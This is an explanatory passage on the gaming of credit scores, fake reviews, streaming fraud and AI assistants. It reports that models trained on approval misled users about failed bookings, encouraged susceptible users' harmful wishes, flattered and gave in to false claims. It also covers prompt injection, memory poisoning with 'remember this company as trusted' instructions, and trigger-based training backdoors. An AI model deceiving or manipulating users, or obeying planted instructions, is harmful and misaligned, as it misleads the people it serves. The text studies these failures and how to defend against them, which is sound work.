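Another objection is that gaming is harder for some groups than others. In the Kenya experiment, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Self-described technical skill explained little of this difference, since it made changes only 9% easier on average.

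Suppose a point costs applicants $2 in one group and $4 in another, so those in the second group can gain only five points each. Each group has one applicant at each whole score.

| Pass mark | $2 group passes from | $4 group passes from | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 55 | 15 undeserving applicants accepted |
| 65 | 55 | 60 | 5 undeserving applicants accepted, all from the $2 group |
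| 70 | 60 | 65 | 5 deserving applicants rejected, all from the $4 group |

No single mark is right for both groups, and every mark between 65 and 70 also gives five wrong decisions. Whichever mark the lender chooses, the mistakes favour the people who can game the score more easily. A separate mark for each group would fix the selection, but the lender would have to know which group each person belongs to, and if the groups are ethnic or religious, separate marks may well be illegal.

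Differences in how easily people can raise their scores can occasionally help the lender. If good borrowers find it easier than bad ones do, the effort itself helps the lender tell them apart. The economist Michael Spence argued similarly in 1973 that a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, provided that able people find it easier to get one.

### Gaming a score or really improving

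So far, we have assumed that an applicant who raises her score from 50 to 60 has changed only the number. But if the score comes from an exam and she raised it by studying, she now deserves to pass, and a lender or school that raises the pass mark to 70 will reject people it should accept. In a survey of machine learning with people who respond to incentives, Podimata lists telling these cases apart among the field's main challenges.

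Gaming changes the input X but not the outcome Y, so the relationship between them no longer holds. Real improvement changes both. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Having many books was a sign that a household values knowledge, but buying them does not change what the family values. The purchase may still do some good if the student reads them.

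Digital credit has the same ambiguity. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in their mobile accounts was to qualify for larger loans. Someone who moves money in for a week before applying has gamed the score, but someone who builds up savings over a year may really have become a safer borrower, and the lender should want its rule to encourage that.

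To tell which has happened, a lender needs to know whether changing the behaviour changes repayment. Records from before the rule existed show only that savers repaid more often, not whether saving was the reason. To find out, the lender could pay a random group of borrowers to save and see whether they repay more often than the others.

The Kenyan experiment does not help with this question. Sending fewer texts does not raise anyone's income, so the researchers could treat every response as gaming.

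### Secret or public rules

Secrecy worked well in the experiment. When participants didn't know the rule, the standard model's error was only 3% above its level in control weeks. Experience with government programmes also suggests that disclosing a rule encourages manipulation. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula for deciding who qualified for benefits, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to a study by Camacho and Conover that Björkegren and colleagues cite.

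But a lender can't keep its rule as secret as the experiment did. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody who had seen the public rule for a target later received the secret version. Real borrowers apply repeatedly and can share what they learn. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that one fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and then taken $30,000 in a day. A secret rule can therefore seem robust for months and then fail suddenly, and by then the lender may have approved many bad loans.

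Secrecy also disadvantages applicants, because someone rejected by a secret rule can't check whether the lender made a mistake or find out what would improve her chances. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions, so some lenders can't rely on full secrecy. A vague description might discourage gaming among people who dislike risk, but it would leave them unsure how the lender judges them.

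The 9.3% is the best available estimate of the loss from openness, but it could be too high or too low for a real lender. Participants had a three-part formula and a calculator, which made gaming much easier than it would be with a score based on hundreds of features. But they had only a week to try and could gain only a few dollars, while someone who needs a large loan has a stronger reason to try and more time to learn.

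A lender could also publish its rule and audit some of the people who pass. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) is about audits of this kind. Suppose the lender in the earlier example leaves the mark at 60, audits one successful applicant in four, and cancels the loan and charges $60 if the true score was too low. An applicant at 59 who buys a point then has a 75% chance of gaining $20 and a 25% chance of losing $60. These cancel out, so on average she loses the $2 she spent on the point. For applicants whose true score is above 60, the only burden is the inconvenience of an occasional audit.

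Audits work only if the lender can establish the truth afterwards. A lender can verify an income from payslips or bank statements, at least for people who have them, but it cannot check how many texts someone would have sent if the lender had not been counting them.

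## Fake reviews, fake streams and planted text in ranking systems

Each borrower in the Kenyan experiment could change only one phone's records, but on an open platform one person can create or buy thousands of records that seem to come from as many different people.

Ranking systems in shops and music services are required to rank highly what many people like, and their specification is to count ratings and plays. The environmental assumption is that each rating or play is sincere and independent, meaning that it reflects one person's real experience and wasn't coordinated with the others. If a seller paid for twenty reviews of a kettle, the system would count them like reviews from twenty customers who each liked it, although the paid reviews are not evidence that anyone did.

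### What twenty false reviews do to an average

Suppose a product has 40 genuine reviews that average 3.5 stars, and its seller buys 20 more at five stars. The new average is

(40 × 3.5 + 20 × 5) / 60 = 240 / 60 = 4.0

In general, raising the average of n genuine reviews from a to b takes

n(b − a) / (5 − b)

false five-star reviews. Reaching 4.5 in this example would take 80 of them, because each one adds less as the average approaches five. The number also grows in proportion to the genuine reviews. A product with 400 genuine reviews needs 200 false ones to get from 3.5 to 4.0, while a product with four needs only two.

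### False customers and similar products

False ratings do more complicated damage in collaborative filtering, a method that recommends items to people because others with similar records chose them. The software knows nothing about the items themselves. It treats two products as similar if many of the same people bought both, which it can measure as

(number who bought both) / √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second)

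Suppose 100 people bought a certain tent and 100 bought a lantern, including 40 who bought both. Ten people bought a poor torch, but none of them bought the tent. The torch's seller then sets up 50 fake accounts and uses each one to buy both the tent and the torch.

| Pair | Genuine customers only | With 50 false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Tent and lantern | 40/√(100 × 100) = 0.40 | 40/√(150 × 100) = 0.33 |
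| Tent and torch | 0/√(100 × 10) = 0 | 50/√(150 × 60) = 0.53 |

The shop now recommends the torch to people who buy the tent. The lantern has lost ground too, although nobody touched its records.

Deleting the false accounts may not undo this, because the popularity loop described earlier may already have led real customers to buy the torch. If 30 of the genuine tent buyers have bought it because the shop recommended it, the similarity without the false accounts is 30/√(100 × 40), or 0.47, which is still higher than the lantern's 0.40.

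Buying fifty tents to sell torches is expensive, but the same attack is much cheaper where a single click or play creates a record.

### Amazon sellers who paid for reviews

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied sellers they had observed trying to buy reviews, whereas earlier researchers had mostly inferred fraud from suspicious patterns. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. On an average day the researchers found about 23 groups, with around 16,000 members each, though some people belonged to several. A reviewer bought the product and posted five stars, and the seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

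Research assistants joined the groups and identified roughly 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020, few of them new or badly rated. The typical product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews and 4.5 stars, though reviews bought earlier may have contributed to that rating.

He and colleagues also calculated the cost of a false review for a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. Amazon passes most of the reviewer's payment back to the seller, who loses about $4.40 to sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's 8% commission. Including the cost of the product, the seller spends $19.40 per review. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review must bring in 8.1 extra sales. False reviews are therefore most attractive to sellers of goods that are cheap to make for their price.

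In the weeks after recruitment began, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, their average rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. These figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews, because the reviewers' own purchases count as sales and many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising.

### The purge of March 2020

Amazon accidentally made a better comparison possible when it deleted far more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020. The sellers of 74 products in the sample had started recruiting reviewers just before or during this purge. They had tried to buy reviews like the other sellers, but their products' review counts hardly increased. He and colleagues compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had started recruiting at other times.

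They measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, in which 1 is the best-selling product and a higher number means lower sales. After recruitment began, the rank number of the unlucky products rose by 22%, while that of the others fell by 16%. The successful buyers of reviews therefore had a rank number about 31% lower than if they had followed the unlucky group's path. He and colleagues put the reduction at 45.5%, but that figure is how much the unlucky group's number rose relative to the others'. Either way, the effect is large given that the successful products' total review count had grown by only about 10% more than the unlucky products' count.

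The unlucky group was small, and its products were older and had more reviews, so the researchers matched similar products before comparing them. The purge happened in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what Americans bought. The analysis removes changes that affected all products in a given week, but not those that affected only some kinds of product. The pandemic is a less likely explanation, though, because the effect disappeared when the researchers pretended that the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, and the later date also fell in the pandemic.

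### What happened when the sellers stopped

Economists have argued that fake reviews could help customers. In a model by Dellarocas that He and colleagues discuss, sellers of good products gain the most from them, so buying reviews works like advertising. A good new product could get its first customers this way and then earn honest reviews.

The Amazon data mostly contradict this. One or two weeks after sellers stopped recruiting, ratings and sales began to fall, and ratings ended up lower than before the campaign. The share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruitment started, it exceeded 20% two months after the campaign ended. Some angry customers may have given one star to lower an inflated average rather than because the product was terrible, but even they had evidently expected something better.

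The products rose in search results during the campaigns and stayed higher for at least two months afterwards. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of their reviews, but by then most sellers had already benefited. Half the campaigns lasted six days or less, while half the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared.

Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. That figure counts only what the company caught, so it does not show how many fake reviews got through. An increase from one year to the next could mean more fraud or better detection.

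### Michael Smith's bots

Music services pay for plays, so a fake play can earn money even if it doesn't improve a song's ranking. On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, to 18 months in prison. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), he had pleaded guilty in March to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and must also repay almost $8.1 million.

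Between 2017 and 2024, Smith ran thousands of accounts under false names and used software to play songs he had uploaded. From about 2018, an AI music company supplied the songs, at times thousands a week. He needed so many because the services looked for sudden jumps in a single song's plays. In April 2023, his songs received 81 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music, while Taylor Swift's whole catalogue received 9.3 million.

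The services divide a pool of money according to each track's share of all plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and there are 250 million genuine plays, each worth 0.4 cents. If someone adds 10 million false plays, the value of each play falls to about 0.385 cents. The fraudster takes about $38,500, and an artist with a million genuine plays loses about $154.

Smith's lawyers argued that the harm to each artist was negligible, as Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* reports. In this example they would be right about each artist, but the artists' combined losses equal the fraudster's gain. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months in prison, the probation office for 24 and the defence for none.

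Spreading the plays also limited the damage to rankings. Unlike the Amazon sellers, who wanted to be near the top, Smith wanted each of his songs to stay obscure. His bots would have made his songs look similar to one another in a collaborative filter, but not to anyone else's unless the bots also played other people's music.

Spreading plays across songs does not hide the accounts, though. Smith had up to 10,000 accounts at once. Even if all of them were on YouTube Music, 81 million plays in a month would mean 270 a day for each account, or more than 13 hours of three-minute songs. Limiting how many plays per account earn royalties would have cut his income sharply. In an email that Neumeister (2024) quoted for the Associated Press, Smith boasted of earning $12 million from over four billion plays, about 0.3 cents each. At that rate, an account playing 40 songs a day would earn $3.60 a month,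 less than the price of an individual subscription. This may be why he used family plans, where one fee covers several accounts.

Music Business Worldwide reports that a Danish court sentenced another man to 18 months in March 2024 for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks. The French music service Deezer estimated in 2025 that up to 70% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its platform were fraudulent. This is again a platform's own figure, and it is weak evidence about streaming fraud in general because such tracks received only a small share of all plays.

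### Pages that contain instructions

Text planted on a web page may be able to change how an AI assistant chooses what to recommend, whereas a false review can change a product's score but not how the shop calculates it. When a user asks which invoicing software to buy, for example, the assistant typically searches the web and passes the results and the question to a language model as one long text. If a page contains an instruction to recommend a product, the model may follow that instruction as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

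Using an assistant therefore means assuming not only that signals are independent and sincere, but also that the pages it reads will inform it without directing what it does.

Many assistants also store facts and preferences in a memory for later conversations. An instruction planted there can influence answers for months after the user has left the page. Microsoft (2026) calls the commercial use of this technique "AI recommendation poisoning". Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different texts designed to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The texts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

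Most of the attempts used a button for summarising a page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some versions added whole passages of advertising. All 31 companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons to a website are freely available.

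Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often they worked. It says their success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Its most alarming example, in which a finance director commits millions to a supplier because of a planted memory, is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the danger. The findings show that ordinary companies are trying to manipulate assistants, but not that they have changed what many people buy. However, Microsoft probably missed many buttons on websites, because it looked mainly at links in emails.

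Despite the name, this is evasion rather than poisoning as the first section defines those terms. The attack changes only the model's input, so a user can undo the damage by deleting the stored entry. A model is harder to fix when the planted text was in its training data.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. The quantity seemed to offer some protection against planted text. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be more pages than an attacker could realistically plant.

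Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tried to give models a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In their main experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random words.

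The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places, and also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

They measured the effect by comparing the perplexity (how unpredictable a text is) of each model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 indicated noticeably damaged text. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

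This differs from a review average, where twice as many genuine reviews means it takes twice as many false ones to shift the score by the same amount. A plausible reason is that genuine reviews offset false ones, whereas clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't counteract what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

For the same reason, the result does not show that 250 web pages could make a model prefer a brand. The brand's name would also appear in honest reviews and complaints, and the model would learn from those too. Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours, but both also depended on a trigger. One was switching from English to German. They introduced the other, complying with harmful requests the model would otherwise refuse, during the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again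 mattered much more than their percentage.

Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had inserted it. Retraining could therefore help a developer who has removed the poisoned documents. But the developer first has to notice the backdoor, and ordinary tests are likely to miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

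### Verified purchases and trusted reviewers

Besides accepting reviews only from customers, as the first section mentioned, *Gathering Requirements* suggests giving more weight to people who have written many reviews.

The Amazon sellers had adapted to both. Their reviewers bought the product, so Amazon marked the reviews as verified purchases. Of the reviews that Amazon later deleted, 98% had this mark, compared with 96% of those it kept. Requiring a purchase is still useful against sabotage. A seller who wants to post a bad review of a rival's $25 product has to pay the full price and gets none of it back, which may be why He and colleagues expected few such attacks.

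Giving more weight to experienced reviewers can even backfire. Sellers recruited people with a history of past reviews. Suppose a shop counts experienced reviewers twice, and half of the 40 genuine reviewers in the first example are experienced, with the same average rating as the rest. The genuine reviews then have a total weight of 60. If all 20 false reviewers are experienced, theirs have a weight of 40, and the average is

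(60 × 3.5 + 40 × 5) / 100 = 4.1

That is higher than the 4.0 without any weights.

### Medians and other robust averages

Statisticians often limit the effect of bad data by using an average that a few extreme values barely change, such as the median. This works poorly for star ratings because five stars is a common honest rating, so a fake five-star rating does not stand out as extreme.

Suppose the 40 genuine reviews consist of 12 fives, 10 fours, 8 threes, 6 twos and 4 ones. Their average is 3.5 and their median is 4. After the seller adds 20 fives, the average rises by half a star to 4, but the median rises by a full star to 5 because more than half of all reviews are now fives. A trimmed average, which ignores the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings, also rises more than the ordinary average, from 3.67 to 4.39.

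Another option protects the ratings of products with few reviews. The shop can add, say, 20 imaginary reviews at 3.5 stars to every product before calculating its average. A new product with five fake five-star reviews then shows 3.8 instead of 5.0. The drawback is that an excellent new product with five honest five-star reviews also shows 3.8.

### Finding accounts that act together

A platform can also look for groups of accounts that review the same unrelated products or play the same obscure songs. This directly tests whether the accounts act independently, which is hard to arrange for false accounts run by one seller. Amazon's purge of March 2020 worked roughly this way, since a study by He and colleagues found that the deletions were concentrated on individual reviewers rather than particular products.

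Detectors that look for accounts acting together make mistakes, because fan clubs and families act together too. Suppose 5% of a million reviews are false, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. If all flagged reviews are deleted, 45,000 false reviews and 19,000 honest ones will be removed. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a review would remove fewer honest reviews but miss more false ones.

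Collecting enough evidence of a pattern also takes time, and a short campaign can be over by then. He et al. suggest that when a platform deletes a product's false reviews, it could also lower the product's search position, so that the seller loses what the campaign gained. But a seller might then buy five-star reviews for a rival's product to get it demoted. This would be expensive where reviewers must buy the product, but cheap where anyone can post.

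### Keeping instructions apart from information

Databases once had a similar problem, because a customer could type a command into a form and the database would run it. Software engineers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Microsoft's listed defences include a comparable separation of users' instructions from outside content, along with filters for known attacks, continuous monitoring and settings that let users see and delete stored memories.

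The separation is less reliable in a language model. Developers can mark which text came from outside and train the model not to follow instructions in it, but the model still processes all the text together, and training does not guarantee that it will ignore those instructions. With the summary buttons, the planted instruction arrives as part of the user's own request, so a system that correctly follows the user's instructions and ignores those in web pages would still follow it. Asking users to confirm each new memory would be a better defence against this attack, if they read what they are confirming.

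Even if an assistant perfectly separated instructions from the text it reads, that text could still be false. A page that falsely describes a product as the most reliable on the market contains no instruction. The assistant has the same problem as a shop with false reviews and must determine how many of its sources are independent. Ten websites that repeat one company's press release should count as one source.

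### The US rule on fake reviews

Besides these defences, the law can make manipulation riskier. A rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has banned businesses since October 2024 from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or have not used the product, including AI-generated reviews. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The second ban matters for the Amazon sellers because their reviewers were real customers but got a refund only if they gave five stars.

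Fake reviews were already illegal. He and colleagues mention a 2019 FTC case against a seller of weight-loss supplements who had bought reviews on Amazon. The new rule makes it easier to impose fines, which can exceed $50,000 per violation if the business knew what it was doing.

Whether a fine deters sellers depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false review of the $25 product brings in five extra sales. The seller makes $40 on those sales and spends $19.40 on the review, for a net gain of $20.60. A $50,000 fine would cancel that gain, on average, if the FTC penalised more than about one false review in 2,400. The Facebook groups contained roughly 13,000 requests for reviews a day, some of them duplicates. If each request led to one review, the FTC would have to penalise five or six reviews a day.

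The rule would also be hard to enforce against most of the sellers. Among products whose sellers had a US trademark record, 84% came from sellers in China, where an American agency will struggle to collect a fine. Amazon can remove a listing wherever the seller lives, but the rule does not make a platform liable merely for hosting other people's reviews.

The rule does not clearly cover planted instructions, because a company that tells an assistant to remember it as a trusted source has not written a review. The FTC might still treat planting them as a deceptive practice under its general powers.

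## Chat assistants trained on user approval and on text from earlier models

A chat assistant can get worse even if nobody buys ratings or plants text, because its own answers end up in the training data for later versions. This creates two feedback loops. Users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train the next version to produce more of what users liked. People also publish answers on the web, where developers collect text for new models.

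### How approval becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some that the company uses, including whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

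The requirement is that answers help the user, and the specification is to produce answers with a high reward. If user approval is part of the reward, the design relies on the environmental assumption that approval measures helpfulness. Users can tell whether an answer is clear and friendly, but they often can't tell whether it is right. Someone who gets praise for a bad business plan may not find out it was bad for a year. Clicks are a similarly flawed measure for recommenders, but a recommender can only choose from its catalogue, while a chat assistant can write whatever wins approval.

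Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the rewards are

- candid answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w
- flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer wins once the weight w exceeds one third. A team that adds thumbs data at a weight of 20% will see no problem, since the candid answer still wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Another team may get the same result when it tests a different signal with the same bias at 20%. If the company then uses both signals, their combined weight is 40% and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

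### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised nearly everything. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that it replied "I am so proud of you" when a Reddit user told it he was going to stop taking his medication.

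By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two accounts of the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second account, published on 2 May, was more detailed and more cautious. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

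In its second account, OpenAI blames the thumbs data only in part. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said memory made flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. All this was an early assessment. To find out how much the thumbs data contributed, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without that data and compare the results. Neither account mentions such an experiment, and outsiders can't run it.

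Some of the trouble may have started before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint from *The New York Times*, says that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a flood of puzzling emails in March from people who had had incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. The update can't have caused those conversations, but it may have made similar ones more common.

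### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small random group of users while everyone else kept the old one. Those users seemed to like the new model.

The A/B test was very unlikely to detect the problem. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied on the same assumption as the new reward signal. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The fixed test questions did not depend on user approval, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery.

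Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off, but they complained mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI released the model anyway, giving more weight to its favourable metrics than to these impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then announced that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for flattery to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible response to the business-plan problem, but the labels would arrive late, as Zillow's did, and a rating that arrives after a year can't guide next month's update. OpenAI did not promise in either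 account to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

Ratings encourage flattery only if people rate flattering answers higher. The evidence suggests that people rate them slightly higher on average, but much higher in some situations.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three collections of human judgements comparing AI answers. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the agreement was appropriate, because agreeing with a correct statement isn't flattery.

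In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from two models, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 percentage points, compared with 10.6 in a set of comparisons by paid workers and 1.5 in a set by annotators from five countries. Much of this preference concerned claims where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the common explanation that models flatter because human feedback teaches them to.

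The breakdown is more relevant to OpenAI's case than the average. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters preferred agreement by 23.4 points, while annotators in the five-country collection slightly preferred the less agreeable answers (−2.3 points). Arena voters are probably more like the people who rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs up or down, since both judge answers to their own questions. Approval may therefore be a poor guide in the conversations where users most need disagreement.

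By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people rated a more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning and were then randomly given no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more flattering.

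The ordinary chatbot flattered participants too, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leaning by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. In an accompanying survey of 249 researchers, only 10% had predicted an effect that large in this direction. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the answers outweighed the flattery.

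The two results are compatible if people like some flattery but not a lot. The more flattering chatbot flattered users much more than the chatbots companies currently sell. Investing and giving are also less personal than a quarrel with a spouse, where Arena voters' preference for agreement was strongest. Average results also reveal little about a small group of users who react differently.

### Training on simulated users

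*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, focused on that small group. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval alone. Experimenting on real people would have been unethical, so other language models played the users. In each round, the model answered these simulated users, they rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the ratings. The experiment used about 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds.

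| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention of an error, which the user could not see | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A pleasant experience after doing something harmful | Leave out the harmful consequences |
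| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model had been safety-trained and at first behaved well in nearly all these situations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family, Gemma-2, gave similar results.

In these first tests every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users susceptible. These users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded good advice, and the model learned to give it to them while encouraging the harmful wishes of the 2%.

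Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation. Among ordinary users, 80% approve of honest advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while among susceptible users the figures are 20% and 90%. Giving everyone honest advice gets an approval rate of 78.8%, and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6%. Giving honest advice to ordinary users and encouragement to susceptible ones gets 80.2%. Training on approval therefore favours targeting susceptible users, but a manager would see only a rise of 1.4 percentage points, which looks like a small improvement.

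Standard public tests for flattery and toxic language also often missed the harm, with the trained models scoring about the same as the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores, because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking test, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

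It is no surprise that the model learned to cause harm, since the researchers wrote simulated users who reward it. The experiment can't show how many real users behave like this, but it does show that they need not be common for a model to learn harmful behavior. If 2% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 had been susceptible, that would have been ten million people a week. But OpenAI's thumbs data were one signal among several, while the model in the experiment had no other signal to restrain it.

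### Flattery in the models of 2026

Chat assistants continued to flatter users after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models praise people more than they deserve. The method estimates how much praise a contribution deserves, given its quality and what one would expect of the speaker, and subtracts this from the praise in the answer. For example, a five-year-old deserves a compliment for simple arithmetic, but an engineer doesn't.

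Excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied far more by subject than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of chemistry answers and 41.9% of moral reasoning answers, and GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. Moral arguments can't be checked as right or wrong the way chemistry answers can.

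These percentages depend on what counts as excessive, and people disagree about that. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled the answers agreed only moderately with each other (a score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and less with the researchers (0.45). The ranking of subjects is more reliable than any single figure because the gap between chemistry and morals is large.

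Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery in newer models. This is some evidence against a loop that strengthens with each round of training, although companies may have prevented one by testing for flattery before release. Neither study can show how much of the remaining flattery comes from user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another possible source when they trained a small model with an AI judge in place of people. Telling the judge to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points, compared with instructions that played those qualities down.

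### Loops within a conversation

An assistant's answers can also influence its later answers without retraining, because the model receives the whole conversation so far as input. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes such loops. In one experiment, a model wrote Twitter posts and then revised them based on how much engagement earlier versions had attracted. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic.

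More recent models still give in to users over a long conversation. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who never concedes. The simulated user began with a question that contained a false claim or a stereotype, then raised a new objection after every answer, for up to 25 turns. A conversation collapsed if the assistant stated the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations that collapsed.

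| Model | False claims: 5 turns | False claims: 25 turns | Stereotypes: 5 turns | Stereotypes: 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include conversations in which the first answer already lacked the correct information (2% to 8%). Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88 of 100 verdicts.

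Tang and colleagues analysed collapses in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of these collapses, from which they infer that the model chose to please the user. The finding rules out simple ignorance in those cases, but it is weak evidence of a motive because written reasoning is not always a reliable record of what produced an answer.

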